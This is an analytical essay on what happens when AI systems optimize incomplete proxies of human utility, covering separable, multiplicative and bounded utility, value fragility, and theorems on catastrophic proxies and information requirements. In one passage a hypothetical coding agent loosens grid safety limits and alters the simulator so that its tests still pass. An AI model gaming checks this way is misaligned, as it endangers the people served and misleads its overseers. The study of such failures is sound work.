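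Such a test could still miss a sudden change beyond its range. The factory's workers went from completely safe with robots that made 2 units of output to completely unprotected with robots that made 3. Engineering estimates would also help, such as how much usable material or energy an attribute ties up and how fast the cost of extracting it is falling.

Theory alone is unlikely to settle whether omitted attributes compete with the proxy for resources. According to Kovarik and colleagues, a model that could test the argument must let the machine dismantle almost any part of its environment, and it can't treat things like happiness or harm as basic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats its attributes as basic, so it can't show whether a machine could separate them. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets all their conditions might be too complex to analyze.

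The objection is strongest for systems with few possible actions, and the reply is strongest for systems that can rearrange almost anything. None of this evidence shows how capable a system must be before the reply is stronger than the objection.

### Holding omitted attributes fixed

If the harm comes from moving resources out of omitted attributes, an obvious remedy is to forbid it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and whose proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes set to those levels. As long as the machine obeys the rule, the proxy equals true utility (Proposition 2), so increasing one increases the other by the same amount. The first NeurIPS reviewer called this result more a definition than a theorem.

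How well the rule works depends on how the attributes are related. With separate budgets, it works perfectly: the machine raises x to 10 and leaves y at 7. With a shared budget of 10 units, it also works well from (2, 5), because 3 units are unused and the machine can use them to reach the best state, (5, 5). But from (2, 8) the machine can't do anything, because it can raise x only by taking from y, even though y is plentiful. With joint production, the rule blocks all progress, because raising x also raises y, which the rule forbids.

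A NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar problem with the example of the growing tree, which the machine would have to keep cutting back. The reviewer concluded that the remedy suits only a static environment, where nothing but the machine causes change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reply didn't address the point, and the reviewer didn't change their assessment.

One way to save the tree is to penalize the machine for making the world differ from what it would have been without the machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalize AI systems in this way. The machine would then let the tree grow, but it still couldn't use joint production to improve y.

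A one-sided rule would handle both cases. If the machine may raise omitted attributes but never lower them below their starting levels, true utility is always at least as high as the proxy, because people want more of every attribute. Any gain in the proxy therefore leaves people better off than at the start. The rule doesn't help at (2, 8), where people would be better off with less y. It also requires the machine to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has fully listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is a fundamental difficulty. Early research tried to get around this by limiting changes to the world as a whole, but such a limit can also prevent changes that people want.

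## Additively separable utility and the limit it puts on loss

When a machine drives an omitted attribute to its minimum, people lose whatever that attribute was worth to them, and they may also lose some of the value of everything else. Someone without food, for example, gets little pleasure from music. Under additively separable utility, each attribute contributes an amount that depends only on its own level, so running out of one doesn't reduce what the others contribute.

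Whether utility is a sum depends on people's preferences. A weaker condition concerns how they rank states. A stronger one concerns how they choose between gambles, and we need it to conclude anything about the size of a loss.

### Rankings that fit a sum

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if people rank combinations of those attributes the same way regardless of the levels of the others. Suppose Ben takes sugar in tea but not in coffee. When he has sugar, he prefers two cups of tea and one of coffee to one of tea and two of coffee, but when he has none, his preference reverses. Tea and coffee are then not preferentially independent of sugar, so no sum of separate terms for tea, coffee and sugar can describe his ranking.

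In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that if at least three attributes matter and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, some additively separable function ranks all the states correctly. The theorem also requires that people can compare any two states consistently, that the attributes vary continuously, and that the ranking doesn't jump when an attribute changes slightly.

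The proof measures every attribute in the same unit. Suppose a family cares about food, housing and leisure, and uses one hour of leisure as the unit. The family finds how much extra food would exactly make up for losing that hour. Starting from that larger amount of food, it finds how much more would make up for losing the same hour, and so on. This divides food into steps of equal value, and preferential independence ensures that the steps don't depend on housing. The family can divide housing into steps in the same way, and the total number of steps then ranks the combinations.

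With only two attributes, changes in one that are equal when measured against one change in the other can be unequal when measured against a different change. If people always want more of both x and y, each is preferentially independent of the other, yet no sum of a function of x and a function of y ranks states the same way as x + y + x²y. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows how far the conditions for an additive utility can be relaxed. An attribute is solvable, roughly, if some change in it can always exactly offset a change in another attribute. Independence alone guarantees a sum only if at least three attributes are solvable, but two are enough if preferences also meet a consistency requirement called the Thomsen condition.

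Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, says an additive function fails for wealth and breathable air, because the wealth needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left. This is a good objection to a weighted sum of the attribute levels, which is the function Abbas has in mind, but not to a sum of curved terms. If utility is ln(air) + ln(wealth), making up for the loss of one unit of air takes 11% more wealth when there are ten units and 100% more when there are two.

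### Gambles and the 50-50 test

Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines utility independence, which is a stronger condition than preferential independence. A group of attributes is utility independent of the others if people rank gambles over that group the same way regardless of the levels of the other attributes. A certain outcome is a gamble with only one possible result, so utility independence implies preferential independence, but the reverse isn't always true.

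Utility is guaranteed to be a sum only under additive independence, a stronger condition than utility independence. It requires people to care only about how likely each level of each attribute is, not about which levels occur together. Peter Fishburn studied the condition in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard part of decision analysis.

The usual test for additive separability compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the good level of both attributes and tails gives the bad level of both. In the second, heads gives the good level of x with the bad level of y, and tails gives the reverse. Each toss offers a 50% chance of the good level of x and a 50% chance of the good level of y, so anyone whose utility is a sum is indifferent between them. If the attributes are having a left shoe and having a right shoe, almost everyone would choose the first toss,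 because one shoe is nearly useless. If they are having each of two umbrellas, most people would choose the second, which guarantees them one.

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, utility is either a sum or takes Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form:

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at its best, and U also runs from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. The constant k measures how the attributes interact. It is positive for people who prefer the first coin toss and negative for people who prefer the second. As k goes to zero, the formula approaches the sum k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ.

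Twenty attributes form about a million groups, too many to check one by one. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) showed that it is enough to make as many assumptions as there are attributes, each about either a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble over one. The 1976 paper shows how a few independence conditions imply others. Suppose health and income as a pair are utility independent of the remaining attributes, and so are income and leisure. Then the same holds for each of the three alone, for health and leisure as a pair, and for all three together.

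Real preferences may fit neither form. Abbas points out that if health and wealth were utility independent of each other, people's attitude to financial gambles would never change with their health. In one of Abbas's examples, a cancer patient is neutral about financial risk at full quality of life but avoids it at any lower quality. The patient also considers an outcome the worst possible if either health or consumption is at its minimum, however good the other is.

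### How a sum limits the loss

Suppose true utility is a sum and the proxy is the correct sum of the terms for its own attributes. Let s be the best feasible state and p the state that maximizes the proxy. The loss from choosing p instead of s has two parts:

loss = (proxy terms at s − proxy terms at p) + (omitted terms at s − omitted terms at p).

The first part can't be positive, because s is feasible and no feasible state has a higher proxy score than p. In the second part, no omitted attribute at p can be below its floor. So the loss is at most

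the sum, over the omitted attributes, of uᵢ(level of i at s) − uᵢ(floor of i).

The proof doesn't need diminishing marginal utility or a shared budget, and it works with any other feasible state in place of the best one. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being are both 5 in the best state and have floors of zero, so the limit on loss is 10. The actual loss is only 5.86 because the resources taken from those two attributes raise revenue and engagement quality.

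The limit on loss is finite only if the omitted terms are bounded below, so it is infinite for logarithmic terms with a floor of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can include separability among their sufficient conditions for arbitrarily large losses because their other conditions force each term to fall without bound as its attribute does. In the earlier example with U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, a budget of 10 and a floor of −10 for y, the limit and the actual loss are both about 22,026. Separability confines the loss to the term for y, but that term can fall as far as the floor on y allows.

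A proxy that also misweights its own terms can lose value among the attributes it includes. Neth mentions a designer who doesn't know the true weights and adds the attributes up. Suppose the proxy multiplies each correct term by some factor, and the largest factor is r times the smallest. Between s and p, some of the proxy's terms rise by a total of G and others fall by a total of L. The proxy scores p at least as high as s, so under its weights the rises must at least offset the falls. G is therefore at least L/r, and the extra loss, L − G, is at most L × (1 − 1/r). With correct weights, r is 1 and there is no extra loss. As r grows, the extra loss can approach the whole value of the included terms above their floors.

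### Twenty attributes

Suppose 100 units of a resource are available for 20 attributes, and s units of an attribute contribute s/(1 + s) to utility, which starts at 0 and approaches 1 as s grows. The best plan gives every attribute 5 units, for a contribution of 0.83 each and a total of 16.67. Optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes divides the 100 units equally among the others.

| Attributes omitted | Total utility | Loss | Limit on the loss |
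|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.97 | 4.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 13.04 | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.09 | 45% | 50% |
| 19 | 0.99 | 94% | 95% |

Omitting one attribute costs little, but a sum gives little comfort to a designer who has captured only one attribute in twenty.

Weighting attributes wrongly can be worse here than omitting them, as it was for the household with logarithmic utility. Giving one attribute a hundred times its proper weight causes a 7.7% loss. Doing the same to ten attributes causes a loss of about 40%, nearly as much as omitting the other ten. Cross and colleagues' theorem implies that even a proxy that includes all 20 attributes can lead to the worst state on the Pareto frontier, where all 100 units go into one attribute and the loss is 94%.

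If we multiply the 20 terms instead of adding them, the best plan is still 5 units each, but omitting one attribute makes the product zero. Keeney and Raiffa's form covers the cases in between. In the next table, 20 attributes are equally important, and one falls from its best level to its worst while the others stay at their best.

| k | Utility of one attribute alone | Loss when one is missing |
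|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0 (a sum) | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50% |

Even when a single attribute alone is worth only a millionth of all 20 together, losing one of the 20 removes only half of the utility. Losing one attribute removes all of the utility only if utility is a pure product of the attributes, which is the limit of the formula as k grows.

### The same ranking with a finite or an infinite loss

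Like the two versions of Stone–Geary utility, xy and ln x + ln y rank all states with positive x and y identically. In the ten-unit example, optimizing a proxy for x lowers ln x + ln y without limit, but lowers xy only from 25 to 0. Debreu's theorem establishes only that some sum ranks the states correctly, so it doesn't determine how large a loss is.

The 50-50 test can distinguish the two functions. Let the good level of each attribute be 9 and the bad level 1. If utility is xy, the first coin toss gives an average utility of 41 (half of 81 plus half of 1) and the second gives 9. If utility is ln x + ln y, both give 2.20.

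### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. In one example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimized experience forever. In another, a mind values everything people do except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. A third mind feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends but does neither.

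The argument depends on two claims. The first is that the missing values would not come back by themselves. A mind without boredom has no reason to regard its goals as mistaken, and Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. In effect, he is claiming that the omitted attribute ends near its floor. The second claim, about utility, is that losing just one such value can make the future worthless. Yudkowsky grants that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but thinks more than one kind of loss would do so by itself.

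This second claim is incompatible with additive utility if value is lowest when every attribute is at its floor. If that state has a utility of 0 and the best state has 100, the attributes' contributions in the best state add up to 100, and omitting an attribute lowers utility by at most its contribution. At most one attribute can contribute more than 50, so there is at most one whose omission could destroy most of the value. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of three qualities (sympathy, boredom and consciousness) would destroy most of the future's expected value.

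Yudkowsky describes a universe full of paperclips, which lacks everything people care about, as valueless and dull rather than horrific. This fits a product better than a sum. A sum could still fit if value could fall below zero. For example, losing consciousness could take value from 100 to 0, and losing novelty as well could take it to −100. But if zero is the lowest value, as his description suggests, the loss is finite for any given amount of resources, since people lose at most everything they could have had.

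A mixed function fits the essay best. Suppose two of the 20 attributes, consciousness and novelty, multiply the sum of the other 18, with the same terms as before. Omitting one of the 18 loses 4.4% of the value, while omitting consciousness or novelty loses all of it. The danger of an incomplete proxy then depends mostly on which attributes it omits, not on how many.

The boredom example is open to dispute. Some people think a happy experience is just as good the thousandth time, as long as whoever has it doesn't remember the others. For them, value adds up over moments, and a universe that replayed one wonderful experience would be extremely good. Yudkowsky's verdict requires the value of each moment to depend on what happens in the others, and he supports this by appealing to the reader's intuition.

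The consciousness example is more convincing, but it may depend on how we describe the attributes. Abbas separates attributes that people value directly from those that matter only through something else. The maintenance cost of a house, for example, matters only through the house's total cost. Consciousness might matter because joy and friendship require it. If we list "joy that somebody feels" as one attribute, value could still be a sum, and a proxy that included this attribute would protect consciousness without mentioning it. But it would be hard to measure felt joy rather than its outward signs, and a proxy that counted only the signs would still permit Yudkowsky's empty universe.

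Another reply is that any capable mind needs some curiosity and an accurate picture of the world, so novelty and contact with reality would never fall to zero. Even small amounts matter a great deal when the terms are multiplied. In the 20-attribute example, keeping one unit of the omitted attribute would preserve 68% of the value, and keeping a tenth of a unit would preserve 13%. But a mind that explores only when it is useful might keep far less, and curiosity does nothing to preserve consciousness.

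The essay's examples also remove a value completely, but it concludes that the future must inherit human values in detail. A product is much less sensitive to small errors than to omissions. Suppose the proxy halves one attribute's importance by raising its term, one of the 20 multiplied together, to the power of a half. The machine then gives that attribute 3.5 units instead of 5, and the loss is about 2%. Multiplicative value therefore supports Yudkowsky's warning about leaving something out, but it doesn't show that every detail has to be right.

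## Bounded utility and finite worst-case loss

A utility function is bounded below if it never falls below some fixed number. If it is also bounded above, no loss can exceed the distance between the two bounds, whatever happens to floors, quantities or resources. Bounded utility rules out unlimited loss by definition, but people can still lose nearly all the utility between the bounds.

### Bounded utility breaks the compactness condition

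The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Neth gives a short proof that no utility function with a lower bound can meet this condition. If utility never falls below zero, the set for u = 0 contains every feasible state. Lowering an attribute always leaves a state feasible, and the condition ignores any minimum values the attributes may have, so the set has no lower bound and is not compact.

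The theorem's conclusion also fails, because if utility never falls below zero, no floor is low enough to bring it down to −1.

Neth considers this a weakness of the theorem, because a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the happiness and beauty example, Neth maps the true utility, x + y, to a value between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))). The best state stays the same, and a machine that maximizes happiness still ends up with no beauty.

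The table shows how much people lose with this bounded utility function for three lower bounds on beauty. The best state has a utility of 0.999.

| Floor of y | Final x + y | Final bounded utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0.986 | 0.013 |
| −5 | −0.68 | 0.336 | 0.66 |
| −100 | −95.68 | almost 0 | 0.999 |

The loss is trivial in the top row and almost total in the bottom row. How bad a loss of 0.999 is depends on what 0 and 1 represent. If 1 is a flourishing world and 0 is one where everyone has died, a loss of less than one unit can mean human extinction.

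A small change to the theorem makes it cover this case. Its proof deals with one utility level at a time and needs compactness only at that level. With Neth's bounded function, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set for every u above zero. So for any level above zero, a low enough floor makes optimizing the proxy end at or below that level. The same holds for any utility function made by compressing one that meets the original condition into a finite range without changing the ranking. The loss is then bounded, but it can come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss. Neth instead proposes two conditions that don't depend on whether utility is bounded. They compare the proxy's result with the best state and with the status quo.

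### The case for bounded utility

The usual argument for bounded utility comes from expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Continuity, one of the theory's standard axioms, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C were small enough. So no outcome can be so bad that a person must refuse every risk of it. Most people's behavior fits this axiom, since they will drive across town for a good dinner despite a tiny risk of dying on the way.

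Continuity rules out any outcome with a utility of minus infinity. In the ten-unit example with U = ln x + ln y, suppose someone with 5 units of each attribute is offered a gamble that would give them 6 of each, but might leave them with 10 units of x and a millionth of a unit of y. They should accept if the risk of the bad outcome is below about 2.4%. If the bad outcome has no y at all, they should refuse at any nonzero risk, even one in a trillion, which violates continuity.

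But continuity alone doesn't give utility a lower bound. Every positive quantity of y has a finite logarithm, so a person with logarithmic utility would accept a small enough risk of ending up with any such quantity, even though there is always a worse one. The argument also requires gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, the best known of which is the St Petersburg game.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the St. Petersburg paradox in 1713. In the modern version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The average winnings are ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on. Each term is 1, so the total has no limit, and a player who cares only about average winnings should pay any price to play. Yet the player wins $4 or less three times out of four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramér suggested in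 1728 that a sensible person gets no more from twenty million coins than from ten million, which amounts to an upper bound on utility. He also showed that the average is finite if the value of money grows with its square root. But diminishing marginal utility solves only the version with fixed money prizes. The problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough that the prize for n tosses is worth 2ⁿ units of utility.

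Losses can produce the same problem. Suppose true utility includes ln y, and an AI system leaves e^(−2) units of y with probability one half, e^(−4) with probability a quarter, e^(−8) with probability an eighth, and so on. Some y always remains, and every outcome has finite utility. But the average of ln y is −1 − 1 − 1 and so on, which is minus infinity. If continuity applies to gambles like this one, people must be willing to accept some small risk of it. With unbounded utility they can't, because even the smallest chance of it makes the average minus infinity. Someone who accepts continuity for infinite gambles must therefore give utility a lower bound, and the original game requires an upper bound for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow defended bounded utility as necessary to avoid the paradox, and it identifies continuity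 as the crucial assumption.

Critics such as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismiss the game as unrealistic. Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar, because no bank has unlimited funds. Hájek and Smithson replied in 2012 that the average payoff is still infinite if there is any chance that the offer is genuine. In the version with losses, one system might have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the gamble over y and another a 99% chance. Both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so we can't use expected utility to rank the second as worse.

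*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives a different argument that doesn't use continuity. In its example, Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket to a separate but identical game in exchange for hers, and Lin spends $50 travelling to make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, whose result is still unknown, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so Lin was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

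Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, someone who would prefer A to B whatever the answer to a question turned out to be should also prefer A to B before knowing the answer, even if the list of possible answers is infinite. Savage made the version with finitely many answers a central part of decision theory, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting it support the infinite version equally well. The infinite version rules out unbounded real-valued utilities.

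Russell and Isaacs's argument doesn't rule out infinitely bad outcomes. They reject continuity as a requirement of rationality, and regard mathematical convenience as the main reason for assuming it. Their condition forbids only an endless sequence of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good, or twice as bad, as the one before. A person could therefore treat the loss of all consciousness as infinitely worse than any other loss without ending up like Lin. But they couldn't have logarithmic utility all the way down to zero, because the quantities e^(−2), e^(−4), e^(−8) and so on would have utilities of −2, −4, −8 and so on, each twice as bad as the one before. Of the two arguments, only the one from continuity rules out the Midas case, in which having no food is infinitely bad.

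### The case against bounded utility

The main objection to bounded utility is that it makes people almost indifferent to very large stakes. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and someone is already at 0.999. No gain can add more than 0.001, so they will reject any improvement, however large, that adds more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling to zero.

The same thing happens with losses. Someone at a utility of 0.001 would accept a 99.8% chance of an outcome worse by any amount in return for a 0.2% chance of the best outcome. If an AI system had already done great harm, a person with bounded utility might therefore count a far greater harm as only slightly worse. If the number of deaths can grow without limit, a lower bound on utility means that further deaths eventually count for almost nothing.

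This objection is weaker when the stakes are finite. A utility function that falls by one unit for each death among 8 billion people has a lower bound, even though each death counts equally. The difficulty arises only when there is no limit on how many lives, or how much else of value, could be at stake, which might be the case if we count all future generations.

Unbounded utility has a matching cost. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

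- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up a sure thing, no matter how good, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- **Timidity:** it permits passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- **Non-transitivity:** it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Bounded utility leads to timidity, but expected utility theory with no upper bound on utility leads to recklessness, so the strangeness of one is not enough reason to adopt the other.

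*Utility need not be bounded* defends unbounded utility by arguing that the axiom systems of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and others imply bounded utility only because they share a defect in how they handle infinite gambles. It modifies Savage's axioms to allow some preferences with unbounded utility, as well as every preference they allowed before. A reader's reply to the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests that unbounded utility causes no trouble if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough and we consider only finite mixtures of gambles. For example, if y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of ln y is −1, even though ln y has no lower bound.

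Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that if infinite gambles are allowed and utility is unbounded, a coherent person who gives the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value can't be indifferent between all gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Such a person's choices must depend on something besides prizes and probabilities, which conflicts with the usual theory.

In ordinary life, one can reasonably defend unbounded utility by arguing that extreme outcomes are unlikely, because few processes push anything valuable all the way to zero. This defense is weaker for incomplete objectives. A machine that maximizes x in the ten-unit example drives y towards zero, so the extreme outcome becomes the expected one.

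Someone who accepts bounded utility can also distinguish how bad an outcome is from how much weight it gets in a gamble. They might hold that two billion deaths are twice as bad as one billion, but that a risk of two billion deaths should count for less than twice as much as an equal risk of one billion. The harm from an incomplete objective could then be unlimited even though the utility they use to evaluate gambles is bounded. Because cardinal utility is defined by choices between gambles, anyone who takes this view needs another way to measure how bad outcomes are.

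### Proxies that pass a test and still lead to the worst state

Cross and colleagues study bounded value directly. They ask whether an AI system can pass a test of its values and still bring about the worst outcome. In their scenario, researchers train the system, test whether its scores for states of the world are close enough to human values, and then let it optimize.

They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a set of scores, an initial probability for each state and a level of optimizing power, and returns new probabilities. It must have these properties:

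- With no optimizing power, the probabilities don't change.
- More power never lowers the average score.
- As power goes to infinity, the probability of a score below any level short of the maximum goes to zero.
- In the same limit, the average score approaches the maximum.

For bounded scores, the last two properties are equivalent. The exponential weighting in the railway example is one optimizer, and another goes directly to a state with the highest score.

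A proxy is η-catastrophic if the average value to humans ends at η or below as power goes to infinity, for every optimizer and every set of initial probabilities. People then lose at least the difference between the best possible value and η. In the railway example, where the system gives the crash the highest score, η is 0 and the loss is 0.9. This definition is demanding enough to exclude some dangerous proxies. If the system gave its highest score to both the crash and the best setting, the proxy would not count as catastrophic, because some optimizers would choose the best setting.

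Suppose first that the test limits the share of states that the system scores wrongly. If humans regard no state as perfect, a single wrong score can make a proxy catastrophic, as the railway example shows. With 20 switches instead of two, the railway has about 1.05 million settings, so even a test that allows only one wrong score per million settings can pass a catastrophic proxy.

Perfect states make the test more effective. If humans give the maximum score to 10,000 of those settings, a catastrophic proxy must score all 10,000 wrongly and also give the top score to one of the worst settings. That takes 10,001 errors, or about 1% of all the settings, so a test that allows fewer would catch it. (This result assumes that humans assign at least three different values.)

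Cross and colleagues consider a continuous world, such as the positions of atoms in a box, and a test that allows a proxy small errors everywhere but large errors only with low probability. They prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however strict these two limits are. To construct one, they take the human value function and add a very thin spike at one of the worst states, which gives that state the highest score. The test is unlikely to sample the spike, but a powerful optimizer will find it.

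A limit on the score's error in every state would limit the loss from choosing the highest-scoring state. If no score is wrong by more than 0.05, that state is worth at most 0.1 less than the best state, since its score might be 0.05 too high and the best state's score 0.05 too low. But nobody can check every state of a complicated world, and testing a sample, however large, provides little information about the states it missed.

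### Listing every attribute

Cross and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 that a proxy can include every attribute and still do great harm. In a bounded feasible set, some proxy that increases with every attribute is η-catastrophic if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less.

One direction is easy to prove. A state that maximizes such a proxy must be on the frontier. Otherwise, another feasible state would have more of some attribute and no less of any other, so it would score higher. If the proxy is η-catastrophic, the maximizing state is worth η or less.

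For the other direction, choose any state s on the frontier. No other feasible state lies in the region "above" s, where every attribute is at least as high as in s, so there is some empty space around that region. Cross and colleagues construct a surface that passes through s and otherwise stays inside this empty space. They show that it can be an indifference surface (a set of states with equal scores) of an increasing proxy. Every other feasible state lies below the surface, so s has the highest score of any feasible state. This works for any state on the frontier, including the one people like least.

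In the ten-unit example with true utility √x + √y, the worst states on the frontier are (10, 0) and (0, 10), each worth 3.16. Optimizing the proxy x + 0.01y leads to (10, 0). The worst feasible state is (0, 0), but optimizing a proxy that increases with both attributes can't lead there, because states such as (5, 5) have more of both and score higher. Including every attribute therefore gives people some protection in this example, because their utility is at least 3.16 instead of zero.

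That protection disappears if the worst state is on the frontier. Suppose a committee must divide all ten of its seats between two groups. Every division is then on the frontier, because one group can gain a seat only if the other loses one. Cross and colleagues show that a total catastrophe requires at least one state like these divisions, which has more of some attribute and less of another when compared with any other state.

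The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a harmful proxy, which depends heavily on the form the proxies take. In the ten-unit example, suppose that training produces a weighted sum of x and y. If the weights are even slightly unequal, optimizing the proxy puts all ten units into one attribute. Suppose instead that training produces √x + w√y, where the correct value of w is 1. Even if w is only 0.5, y still gets 2 units, and people lose only 0.23 of a possible 4.47 in utility. The same worst state exists in both cases, but optimizing the second kind of proxy leads to it only if w is zero or extremely large.

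To estimate a probability, Cross and colleagues would need a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They point out that machine-learning models tend toward simple functions, which is a reason to give simpler proxies a higher probability. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make any particular proxy arbitrarily likely or unlikely. A useful estimate would need evidence about which functions real training methods tend to produce.

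### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a proxy must convey about people's preferences before a highly capable system can safely maximize it. In their model, true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on outcomes. A result counts as a catastrophe if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set by comparison with two baselines.

The contemporary value is the best average reward a system can get without knowing anything about its environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network isn't competent enough to do much good or harm, and will probably fall over and stay there.

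The primordial value is the best average reward that people get when a system knows its environment perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to their preferences. For example, a superhumanly capable robot might rearrange the whole world to achieve a random goal. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be well above it. The safety threshold lies between the two.

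One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the grid shuts itself down. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This makes a major blackout much more likely. An agent that wrote random code would be safer, because engineers would never accept its changes. The designers could correct this flaw once they noticed it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

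Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward at that baseline. The attainability, a, is the probability that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the value of a for the most attainable outcome. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b.

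For example, if t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, the part in brackets is 2.33, so a safe proxy needs at least about 2.3 million bits.

That is a file of about 0.3 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. But if people supply the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice provides at most one bit. That is nearly eight times the largest set of comparisons in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues.

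Attainability (a) affects the result far more than the baseline (b) does. Cutting b from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the minimum only from 2.3 million to 5.6 million bits, while cutting a from one in a million to one in a trillion raises it to 2.3 trillion bits.

Marklund and colleagues' estimates for the coding agent are much larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some are unattainable. But a proxy only has to distinguish a safe outcome from unsafe ones, not describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes about 20 bits. Their estimate is right only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

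### The simple case and independent rewards

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable. We can sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and let the environment make just one group attainable. The system picks whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy score.

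The designers must choose the proxy before they know which group will be attainable. For an average reward of 0.5, the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the groups. With a proxy designed without any information about people's preferences, it would be safe in only 1% of them. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and information about one group doesn't help with any other, so a million groups need 2.3 million bits. The special case also assumes that a policy chosen at random is more likely to be safe than an outcome chosen at random, which creates the gap between the two baselines.

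The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, which means that knowing how people feel about one outcome doesn't help predict how they feel about any other. In reality, someone who learns that people dislike a blackout on Monday can guess that they would dislike one on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The formula is the same, but attainability now means the chance that the system can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable independently of the others. The chance of reaching a cluster is then about one in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. If the system can almost always reach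 some cluster, the minimum is only a few bits.

They reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in exactly the same environments, reaching the cluster is no easier than reaching any one of them, and the minimum doesn't fall. Such a match is plausible for near-identical outcomes, such as two sets of server logs that differ by one line. It is less plausible for broad categories such as "the power stays on", because when one way of keeping the power on fails, engineers have many others. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason for concern only if people's preferences don't generalize across broad categories.

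Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable. But people have spent centuries using roads, medicine and law to make the outcomes they want easier to reach. A capable system would start in a world with that advantage, though it might remove it.

### Gains from limited capability

Marklund and colleagues call their result about limited capability Goldilocks' Law. However few bits people can communicate, some proxy within that limit gives them more than the contemporary value at the right level of capability. The theorem requires only that some policies that look equally good to an uninformed system sometimes differ in actual value.

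In the theorem, the system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies and is penalized for moving away from those probabilities. The optimization pressure is the weight on the proxy relative to the penalty. In effect, the system multiplies each policy's probability by e^(pressure × proxy score).

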